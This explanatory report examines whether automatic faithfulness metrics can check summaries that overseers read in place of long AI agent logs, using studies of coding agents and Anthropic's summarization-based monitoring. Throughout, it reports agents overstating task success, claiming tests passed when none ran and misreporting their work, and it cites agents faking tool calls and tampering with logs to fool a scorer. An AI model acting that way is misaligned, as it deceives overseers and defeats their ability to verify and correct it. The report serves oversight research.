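# Whether automatic faithfulness metrics can be trusted to check summaries used in oversight

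## Summaries in AI oversight and the case for checking them automatically

An automatic faithfulness metric is a program that rates how well a text supports a summary of it, with either a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers built the early ones to check machine-written summaries of news articles, which often contained names, numbers and events that were not in the articles. More recently, the metrics have become relevant to AI oversight, where people often read a summary of what a system did because the full record is too long. A wrong summary gives them a wrong idea of the system. If a metric could reliably confirm that the summary was faithful, they would not have to go back to the record.

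The *source record* is the text a summary is checked against, such as a news article, a court judgment, or the log of an AI system's actions. A *claim* is one checkable statement in the summary. A summary is *faithful* if its source record supports every claim in it, so one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful (the all-claims rule). A summary is *complete* if it includes everything in the record that matters to its reader.

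### Why overseers read summaries

The records discussed here are mostly the logs of AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools. It edits files, runs commands or searches the web, and may hand parts of the task to other agents. Its log holds its messages, tool calls and their results, in order. Engineers measure a log's length in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

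One log can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. The dataset *IdeaTrail* (2026) reports lengths for 1,170 logs of agents that develop scientific ideas. Only 17 of them fit within 64,000 tokens, 347 exceed 128,000, and the longest has 255,865. The run used as a case study in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) was far longer. An agent received a research brief and had to produce a finished machine-learning paper. It launched 79 sub-agents, and the whole system generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. Reading all of that at 250 words a minute would take roughly 650 hours.

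The UK government's AI Security Institute generates thousands of logs in its agent tests, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Pilditch and colleagues describe a "human attention bottleneck". Review requires scarce experts, who must connect events far apart in a log, and their hours cannot grow as fast as the volume of logs.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in mid-2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents at work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning, and those who opened a log skimmed it. They checked the work after the agent had finished, often with shortcuts such as taking the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done. Twelve of the 17 worked at a single company, so the sample is narrow. The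 developers also tended to delegate small tasks, which the interviewers suspect is one reason they felt able to skip the logs. That reason doesn't apply to longer tasks, which also produce longer logs.

### Work reports and monitoring summaries

Overseers meet two kinds of summary, and the difference between them is who does the writing.

A *work report* is an agent's summary of its own work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give an example from a real session. A user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this ensured they would exist before other components queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every database instruction because each chunk of instructions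 began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, but the edit fixed nothing, and the user learned this only by running the program.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and compared each with the log that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They also collected claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users objected. Of the 339 they could classify, 69.3% overstated success, meaning the agent reported finished or working results that the log did not support. Resolving a disputed claim took 4.3 more user turns on average and nearly 13 minutes of agent time.

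The errors tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents that build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with their logs. The logs failed to support nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. One builder, the model Qwen3.6, described its web-research agent as complete and validated, with every citation resolving, even though it had received feedback one round earlier that none of the citations matched.

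A *monitoring summary* is a separate model's description of an AI system's behaviour, written for a human reviewer. For example, a user might repeatedly ask an AI system to click a button on a website. Each request looks harmless, but a summary of all the user's activity can show whether the person is testing the website or running a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. This example comes from the best-documented such system, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in February 2025.

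### Hierarchical summarization

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer through its screen. The usual safeguard is a classifier that scores each exchange separately for known harms. It cannot detect harm that arises only across many exchanges, and it detects poorly the harms that nobody listed in advance. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, added a method that works in stages.

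First, a language model writes an *interaction summary* of each exchange. The summary condenses the user's input and Claude's output, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens of text. It has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language in use.

A model can process hundreds of these summaries at once. It therefore summarises them, usually all those for one user, into a *usage summary*, which breaks the activity down by type and analyses its potential harms. The usage summary also cites a few representative interactions, which a reviewer can read to check whether they support the overall description.

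In the last stage, triage, the model assigns each case to a tier of harm, which its instructions define with examples. Staff use the tiers to decide what to review. The model is also instructed to flag plainly harmful activity outside the listed categories, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

The usage summary is based on the interaction summaries rather than the original exchanges, so mistakes in the interaction summaries can carry over into it. Anthropic staff therefore compared interaction summaries with the original exchanges, which came from both real users and colleagues deliberately trying to misuse the system. They rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Counting "Mostly" as a pass, they judged 96%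 of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether harm had occurred, and 98% complete enough.

Those figures are good for the purpose, but "mostly" allowed minor deficiencies, so the 96% includes an unstated share of summaries that the all-claims rule could reject. To check the usage summaries, a reviewer instead read each summary first and, if it pointed to a possible violation, went on to read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries highly reliable, but this procedure mainly tests summaries that point to a possible violation. If a summary had made harmful activity look innocent, the reviewer would not have gone on to read the original interactions.

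Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview described a monitoring pipeline for internal use that still relied on hierarchical summarization and gave a researcher around 30 summaries of agent logs a week. Others have borrowed the method for research. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how one model cut logs of about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000 and then summarised the results in batches of 36. Another model read these final summaries and proposed hypotheses about how the agents' behaviour had changed during training.

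Human checks like Anthropic's are slow, and someone has to repeat them whenever the summarizing model or its instructions change. Sumers and colleagues said they were focusing on automated measures of summary quality so that they could test summarization techniques more efficiently.

### What one laboratory now scores

By 2026 Anthropic was using models to score work reports on a large scale. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers two relevant instruments.

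Anthropic's classifier for "lying about its own work" flags training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what the model did. Anthropic built it to flag only clear-cut cases. On training tasks shared by several generations of models, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The other is an automated audit. One model puts the new model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a second model acts as an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to score what it reads. The judge scores several dozen qualities separately, including "important omissions" and "false completion claims", where the audited model calls a task complete, successful or verified when it is not. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made false completion claims less often than earlier models.

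The 0.18% and the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues come from different models doing different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't show that the problem has gone away. The 0.18% counts only flagrant contradictions, while the 37.24% counts any claim that goes beyond what the log establishes. The classifier behind the 0.18% also skips every doubtful case by design, which keeps its figure low.

### The statistics

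Researchers test a metric by comparing its output with labels from people who have read the record. Nearly all of these comparisons use the same few statistics.

When both the metric and the people give grades, the usual statistic is a *correlation*. It is 1 when the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they show no such relation, and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order of the grades. None of them shows that a particular score is right, because a metric that scored every summary twenty points too high could still correlate perfectly with the human grades.

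When both give yes-or-no verdicts, everything follows from four counts. Suppose that reviewers have labelled 1,000 claims and found 50 unfaithful, and that a checker has gone through the same claims:

| | Reviewers: unfaithful | Reviewers: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Checker passes the claim | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 80, or 50%. *Recall on unfaithful claims* is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. A *false alarm* is a flag on a faithful claim, and the checker raises 40 of them on 950 faithful claims, a rate of about 4%. Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.62 here.

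The checker's verdict matches the reviewers' on 950 of the 1,000 claims, so its accuracy is 95%. But a checker that never flagged anything would also score 95%, simply because most claims are faithful. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance if each side kept its overall rate of flagging but distributed its flags at random:

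κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the example, *p*ₑ = 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.878, so κ = (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), about 0.59. The checker that never flags anything has a κ of 0.

Researchers also use kappa to measure how far two human readers agree. In the work-report study, two authors independently sorted claims into eleven types of error, and Yang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.757. Two readers can still agree on a wrong answer. Pilditch and colleagues likewise argue that a panel of LLM judges whose members agree may be reliable, but that only comparison with a ground truth, usually an expert's validated judgement, can show that the panel is right.

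Many metrics return a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold below which a claim counts as unfaithful. A higher threshold catches more unfaithful claims but also flags more faithful ones. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, measures performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faithful claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a metric that scores every faithful claim above every unfaithful one has an AUC of 1.

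### The argument for relying on a high score

A high faithfulness score can replace the person who would otherwise compare the summary with its record only if five premises hold.

1. Scores agree with sound human judgement about whether a summary is faithful. "Sound" matters here, because a hurried reader can miss the same errors as the metric.

2. Scores agree with that judgement because they respond to factual errors. A metric might instead pick up some feature of the wording that tends to accompany errors in the test texts, and then there would be no reason to expect agreement on texts where wording and error come apart.

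3. Both of these hold on long technical records. An overseer's source record is more likely to be an agent log of 200,000 tokens, full of code and error messages, than a news article.

4. Both also hold when developers train systems on the score or select systems by it. Anyone who uses a metric to decide which summarization technique to keep is already selecting on the score.

5. A summary without false claims is enough for the overseer. This premise concerns the reader's needs and not the metric, so even a metric that never made a mistake would leave it open. Anthropic's reviewers, for their part, graded completeness separately from accuracy.

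## What it means for a summary of AI behaviour to be faithful

A faithful summary makes only claims that the source record supports, so faithfulness depends on what counts as support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a test that ordinary readers can apply. A source *P* supports a statement *s* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". They told their annotators to apply the test strictly, so a summary failed if it worded something misleadingly, left out important context or changed even a small detail.

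The test needs a statement that a reader can understand on its own. The reader must first use the context to expand "He was 25 years old" into "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out." If readers can't work out what a sentence means, it fails without being checked against the source. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because readers who can see it tend to forgive ambiguity. Work reports often contain sentences like "Fixed" and "Done", whose meaning depends on what the user asked for, so a checker has to read the user's request too.

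The "chosen level of confidence" leaves room for disagreement about how much a reader may infer. A source that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports a claim about his age at the release, although the reader has to do the subtraction. Yang and colleagues found a similar case in an agent log. A report stated that a standard installation command had generated a certain file, as that command normally does. According to the log, the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim, but an automatic detector flagged it. Both verdicts are defensible, but a metric and the people who label its test data need to apply the same standard for which inferences are allowed.

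### What faithfulness does not cover

A claim in a summary can be true and still unfaithful if the source doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article about the candidates for mayor of London didn't give the year of the election, yet the journalist's summary correctly said 2016. Maynez and colleagues would allow correct additions that improve a summary, and they note that researchers had not agreed on this. But they also found that over 90% of what summarizing systems added from outside the article was wrong. An overseer has a further reason to refuse such additions, because a fact from outside the source isn't evidence of what the agent did.

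A faithful claim can also be false. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) used Wikipedia articles altered to contain falsehoods. A summary that repeats a falsehood is faithful to the altered article, while one that gives the true fact is not. Agent logs can also contain falsehoods, sometimes because agents put them there. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways of tampering with them. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs. A summary that reported those faked calls as real could pass every faithfulness check.

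A summary's faithfulness is also separate from the agent's success at the task. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files, then compared what the agents said about their coverage with the files they had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It admitted this in 152 of those runs, so an agent can fail a task and report the failure faithfully. An agent can also do a task correctly and misreport the result. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent created four to-do files, as it should have, but then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct number was 10.

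The remaining runs from the file reviews show the difference between faithfulness and completeness. In 409 runs the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in 213 it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, which is fair from the reader's point of view, but silence is a failure of completeness, and checking the report's claims would not reveal it.

A faithful summary is not necessarily useful, since an agent can avoid false claims by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues describe a report that listed seven places in a program where an agent had supposedly added an explanatory pop-up. At one of them, the agent had added only some supporting code. A good correction would keep the six correct places and flag the exception. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error, but also the six correct places.

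Finally, an unfaithful claim isn't necessarily a lie. An agent that reports reading a file it never opened has overclaimed by Smyth and colleagues' definition, whether it lied, guessed or lost track. Anthropic uses a different standard for honesty. It calls Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because the model more often agreed to assert things "it knows to be false". That judgement requires evidence about what the model knows, which comparing two texts can't provide. A dishonest agent could also mislead its overseer by carefully choosing which true statements to include.

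### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives two examples based on an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary that says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine might be right or wrong, but it can't be checked against the article, which doesn't mention the subject.

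Both summaries are unfaithful, and both kinds of error occur in agents' reports. One agent explained a missing "done" message by saying that the tool never prints it in trial runs, but the user produced a trial run that contained it. Another agent, investigating why an audio player was silent, reported that one component carried no sound. Nothing in the log showed that this component was the cause, though it may have been. Yang and colleagues point out that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

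An overseer should respond differently to contradicted and unsupported claims. The overseer can correct a contradicted claim from the log, but somebody has to run the missing check for an unsupported one. A metric that returns only "unfaithful" doesn't show which response is needed. Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information to settle a dispute about a claim. Yang and colleagues started with 395 disputed claims and left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work.

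### Actions, outcomes and things not done

The evidence a claim needs depends on the kind of claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a language model to extract more than 20,000 claims from coding agents' reports. About 63% described an action, 32% an outcome and 5% something the agent had not done.

An action claim is usually the easiest to check. To verify "Posted PR review comment on PR #22", a reader needs the log entry for the command that posted the comment and a result showing that it worked.

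A claim about an outcome needs a log entry showing that something verified the outcome. One agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions, but it had only searched the test files for words and had never run a test. *LEDGER* (2026) presents a tool for tracing claims back through a log. A reviewer would find what supports the claim, then the action that produced that support, then the check, if any, that validated it. Yang and colleagues count a check only if it concerned the same target as the claim, under the same conditions and in the same state, so a test run before the final edit may be weak evidence about the edited program. They don't require a test in every case, but accept that other evidence can be enough, as it was for the file that the installation command generated.

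Checking a claim that something did not happen requires the whole log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat "I did not modify the config" as supported only if no entry touches the configuration file. A single entry anywhere, including in a sub-agent's log, refutes it. Their automatic rule looks for the file's name, which isn't always enough, since a command that rewrites a whole folder can change the file without naming it. "I read every file" is the same kind of claim, because it means that no file went unread. Such claims are rare in coding reports, but an overseer needs them to judge whether an agent stayed within its limits.

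### How coding agents' reports go wrong

The most detailed classification of unfaithful claims comes from Yang and colleagues. It draws on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and made 1,221 annotations marking episodes where an agent misreported the state of its work. From these annotations, Yang and colleagues drew their 339 withdrawn or corrected claims, which they sorted into four categories and eleven subtypes.

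| Category | Subtype | Claims | The error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Quantities | 11 | A number or its meaning is wrong |
| | Action history | 13 | An action did not happen, or did something else |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | A check did not give the reported verdict |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Source | 3 | Information came from somewhere else |
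| | Object | 13 | The work or result belongs to another part of the program |
| | Artifact state | 12 | The work or result belongs to another version |
| Overstated task success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is missing or still faulty |
| | Condition handling | 71 | The program fails under a condition the claim covers |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 56 | A real step does not establish the promised effect |
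| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Causes | 25 | The agent presents a possible cause as established |
| | Technical rules | 17 | The agent states a false rule about how something works |

Some claims have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Some of the overstated claims accompanied real work. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. Similarly, the agent in the previous section's example added code to create missing database tables, then treated that edit as proof that the tables would exist.

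The 69.3% covers only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users readily notice when a feature still doesn't work but may never notice a wrong explanation of why it broke, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims.

### Three hard cases

Several of these reports are hard to judge because most of what they describe did happen. In one, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch of the main project, so the pull request still showed conflicts.

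"Done" can be checked only when someone reads it against the request. It then means that the pull request contains the merged work, which the log does not support. A checker that only looked for a push would have found one. If the agent had written that it merged the changes and pushed them to the new branch, the report would have been faithful even though the task was unfinished.

Another agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy". The healthy result in the log was for an older version, and later checks found that version still running and the new one not yet started. A checker that tested "the service is healthy" by itself would pass that half of the report, because the service was healthy. But a reader would take the report to mean that the fix was live and working, which was false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing the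 evidence behind agents' claims, distinguishes between sources an agent cites and sources that support its claim. Linking to the health check would have made this report look better supported but no more faithful, because the check was for the older version.

In the third case, the agent hedged its report. It had rebuilt a plug-in and started it successfully in 19 milliseconds, using a stand-in for the program the plug-in was meant to work with. The agent reported that the plug-in "should start normally", but it hung the next time the user tried it. Saying that the plug-in *might* now work would have been faithful. Yang and colleagues judged that the report went further, because it also assured the user that startup would not hang. They suggest that the agent should have reported the test with the stand-in and said that startup in the real program still had to be checked. This case is the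 least clear of the three, and a reader who takes "should" as a serious qualification could reasonably disagree with their judgement.

### One false claim among several

A checker that has judged each claim still has to combine the verdicts. Give each of *n* claims a score *s*ᵢ, 1 if the record supports it and 0 if not. The all-claims rule takes the minimum of the scores, and its main rival takes the mean:

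all-claims score = min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

average score = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

If each sentence counts as one claim, a three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 0 if we take the minimum of the claim scores and 0.67 if we take the mean. Rashkin and colleagues require every claim to be supported.

The average has a weakness for oversight because padding can raise it. Adding seven true but trivial sentences to that summary would raise its average to 0.9, even though the false sentence is still there. An overseer who accepts summaries above 0.85 would then accept this one.

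The all-claims rule fails long summaries more often than short ones, even when their claims are equally reliable. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being faithful, independently of the others. A summary with four claims then passes about 81% of the time and one with 20 claims about 36% of the time, although the expected average across claims is 0.95 for both. An agent could therefore improve its pass rate by reporting less. The rule also gives a report with one unfaithful claim the same result as a report that is wrong throughout. Of the 162 unfaithful reports that Yang and colleagues found in their separate sample, 62 had one unfaithful claim and 57 had three or more.

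The choice between the average and the all-claims rule depends on how the score will be used. Someone comparing two summarization techniques over thousands of summaries can learn something from the average. An overseer who reads one summary in place of the log needs the all-claims rule, because a score of 0.67 doesn't show which sentence to distrust. Verdicts on the individual claims would be more useful to that overseer than either score. Some of the human labels researchers use to test metrics are based on the average, so a metric and its labels can define faithfulness differently even when their verdicts on every claim match.

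Neither rule accounts for how much an error matters. The wrong number of to-do items did little harm. Another agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Anyone who believed the report would have thought the merged code contained the fix. Ramprasad and Wallace call for test sets that record the severity of errors, and Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to focus on the claims that determine what they accept, merge or deploy.

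Severity is better kept as a separate label than built into the faithfulness score. It depends on what the reader is about to do, whereas support depends only on the summary and the record. It is also hard to judge. Tang and colleagues graded the damage in 16,118 episodes in which coding agents went wrong, including many that had nothing to do with reporting. Two human annotators agreed on the grade 71% of the time, and the LLM judge that graded the full set matched their settled answer only 64% of the time, its worst result on any question. The grades also depend on oversight, because the same false claim could do more damage where nobody checks the work. About 90% of the episodes did no more than waste the developer's effort or reduce their trust, but in nearly all of those with a visible resolution, the developer had to object before the agent fixed the problem.

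## How the metrics compute a score

A person checks a summary by reading it against the record, whereas each metric calculates a score based on an assumption about what it means for the record to support the summary. Suppose an agent's log shows edits to three files and no test run. A summary that says "The agent edited three files. All tests passed." is false, while one that says "It changed three files and ran no tests." is true.

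### Word overlap with a reference text

The oldest metrics count the words that a summary shares with a *reference*, a text a person wrote for the same purpose. They never use the source record. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed such a metric for machine translation, on the assumption that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's.

BLEU counts *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive words. Its precision *p*ₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without that limit, "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat", when it deserves no more than 2. A very short candidate can still have high precision, so BLEU also applies a brevity penalty, BP:

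BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*)

Here *c* is the length of the candidate and *r* the length of the reference.

Lin (2004) adapted the idea to summaries in *ROUGE*, but measured recall instead of precision. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. Researchers often combine it with precision into an F1 score.

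Suppose the reference for the agent's log is "The agent edited three files. No tests were run." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the two summaries compare with it as follows:

| | False summary | True summary |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Two-word runs shared | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Three-word runs shared | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Four-word runs shared | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
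| ROUGE-1 F1 | 12/17 = 0.71 | 8/17 = 0.47 |
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0 |

The false summary scores higher because it repeats the reference's first five words exactly. The two words that make it false, "all" and "passed", lose it two matches. The true summary loses more matches because it uses "It changed" instead of "The agent edited" and "ran" instead of "run". The word "no" counts as one match, the same as "the", even though it determines whether the sentence says the agent tested anything.

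The zero comes partly from misusing BLEU. The metric multiplies its four precisions together, so a summary that shares no three-word run with the reference scores zero. An overseer has one summary to judge, but Papineni and colleagues meant the score to be averaged over a whole test collection, and they warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgement.

Lin also proposed a variant, ROUGE-L, that takes account of word order by using the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. ROUGE-L doesn't help with the agent's summaries, because their shared words are already in the right order. It gives them 12/17 and 8/17 again.

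A more basic problem for oversight is that somebody would have to read the log and write an accurate reference, which the overseer could then read instead of the summary. The later families of metrics all compare the summary directly with the source record.

### Likelihood

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, used BART, a language model that turns one text into another. BART takes the source as its input, and the metric computes how probable the summary would be as its output. With *x* for the source and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ for the summary's tokens, the score is

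BARTScore = (1/*m*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

The score is never above zero, and more predictable summaries score closer to zero. This method relies on the plausible assumption that a source makes the statements it supports more probable than those it doesn't. But a word's probability doesn't depend only on the source, since common phrases are probable after almost any source. Yuan and colleagues use the source-to-summary score to estimate fluency and coherence as well as factuality, so a high score could reflect any of them.

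Averaging over tokens also dilutes the effect of a single false word. In a hypothetical example, a summary has seven tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one false token with a probability of 0.01, so its average log probability is −0.67. A true summary in unusual wording, with all eight tokens at 0.5, averages −0.69, so it ranks lower.

To rank the agent's two summaries correctly, BART would have to give "All tests passed" a very low probability after a log with no test run. But "passed" is the obvious word to follow "All tests", whatever the log contains, and "It changed" may well be less predictable than "The agent edited".

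### Entailment

Entailment is much closer to the definition of support. A *natural language inference* (NLI) model judges whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. To use it as a faithfulness metric, a developer supplies the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. For example, in *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to output "1" for entailed and "0" for not entailed. They count a text as supported if the model gives "1" a probability above 0.5.

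Researchers had mostly trained NLI models on pairs of single sentences, and the models did badly on whole articles. Two well-known metrics dealt with this in opposite ways.

FactCC, from Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, checks each summary sentence against the entire document. No large labelled dataset existed for this, so they made one by rule:

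1. A program picks a sentence at random from a news article.
2. To make a consistent example, it keeps the sentence or has a translation system put it into another language and back, which changes the wording slightly.
3. To make an inconsistent example, it negates the sentence or swaps a name, number or pronoun.
4. The language model BERT learns to tell the two kinds apart, given the article.

On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summarizing systems, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same base model trained on existing inference or fact-checking data reached about 52%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates, the share of faithful items that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful items that it flags:

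balanced accuracy = ½ × (faithful passed / all faithful + unfaithful flagged / all unfaithful)

A checker that never flags anything scores 50%, so the 52% is close to useless.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, kept the sentence-level models and cut up the documents instead. SummaC splits both texts into sentences, has an NLI model score the pairs and combines the results. One version, SummaC-ZS, averages without further training, while SummaC-Conv learns how to combine the scores. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4% on a benchmark of six datasets, five points better than earlier work. (The similarity to FactCC's 74% is a coincidence, since the test data differ.)

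Kryściński and colleagues had already rejected comparing one document sentence with one summary sentence at a time, because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of a document. In the agent's log, each edit is a separate entry, so no single entry establishes that the agent changed three files. A single entry also can't establish that the agent ran no tests. A method that pairs single log entries with summary sentences could therefore fail to find support for the true summary.

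A model that takes the whole log as its premise could get both right, but it would have to count the edits and confirm that no entry is a test run. It would also need the right rule for claims that the premise neither supports nor contradicts, which many NLI models label "neutral". Strictly, "All tests passed" may be neutral because the log contains no failing test, and a metric that penalizes only contradictions would then accept it.

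### Question answering

Another family of metrics uses questions to compare the summary with the source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, in which one model generates questions about the summary and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is high if the answers are similar. QuestEval (2021) also generates and answers questions derived from the summary. One advantage of this approach is that mismatched answers show which words of the summary are wrong.

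For the agent's false summary, the model should answer "How many files did the agent edit?" with "three" from both the summary and the log. It should answer "What was the result of the tests?" with "passed" from the summary and give no answer from the log. A model that always extracts some phrase would fail on the second question, so the model must be able to decline. The true summary is harder to check because, when asked how many tests the agent ran, the model has to answer "none" from a log that never mentions tests. The comparison then has to treat "none", "zero" and "no tests" as the same answer.

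The method assumes that the questions cover every claim. If the only question is about the number of files, the false summary gets a perfect score.

### Trained checkers

FactCC was an early model trained specifically to check text against a source. Ramprasad and Wallace describe how the later models that researchers test most often differ in their base model and training data. UniEval (2022) frames the evaluation as a yes-or-no question for the language model T5, and rates coherence, relevance and fluency the same way. AlignScore (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa on a range of tasks, then adds a procedure for splitting texts and combining the scores. MiniCheck (2024) fine-tunes Flan-T5 on synthetic examples.

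These checkers learn what counts as support from the good and bad examples in their training data, so the choice of bad examples matters a lot. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, notes that simulating every kind of error is hard. FactCC's rules always create errors by altering a real sentence from the article. "All tests passed" is a different kind of error, because the log contains no sentence about tests to alter. Newer training sets use language models to write the errors. For *InFi-Check* (2026), several models wrote a claim from each document and linked every sentence to its evidence. The pipeline then produced nine false versions of the claim, one for each type of error, and kept the original as a correct example. A trained checker would judge the agent's summaries correctly only if it had learned from such examples that a report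 of an event needs a record of the event.

### Claim-by-claim checking

FActScore (2023) breaks a text into *atomic* claims, each stating one fact, and checks them one at a time. Its score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which is the average claim score from the discussion of the all-claims rule. RAGAS, a toolkit for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, works the same way, according to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026).

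The false summary splits into two claims, "The agent edited three files" and "All tests passed". If the checker judges both correctly, the summary scores 1 out of 2. The true summary also splits into a claim about edits and a claim about tests, and it should score 2 out of 2. Claim-by-claim checking relies on another method to decide whether the log supports each claim, and that method's mistakes carry through to the score.

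### LLM judges and decision models

An LLM judge's prompt defines what counts as support. The prompt in *ThinknCheck* (2026) supplies a document and a claim, and asks for a short chain of reasoning followed by YES or NO. Its statement that the model has "access to a wealth of information" conflicts with its instruction to use only the facts in the document. Other prompts ask for a grade instead of a verdict, as in ChatGPT-DA, the judge that Ramprasad and Wallace tested.

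Small differences in a prompt can change what counts as an error. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) told two models to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, wrong about a number or date, too broad or embellished. Before publishing, the researchers noticed that only one model's prompt also listed wrong names, so they added the item to the other prompt and ran that model again.

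A judge checking the agent's summaries has to read "All tests passed" as a person would, to mean that tests ran, even though in formal logic the sentence is also true if there were no tests. The judge must also search the whole log for a test run rather than assume one took place because agents usually run tests.

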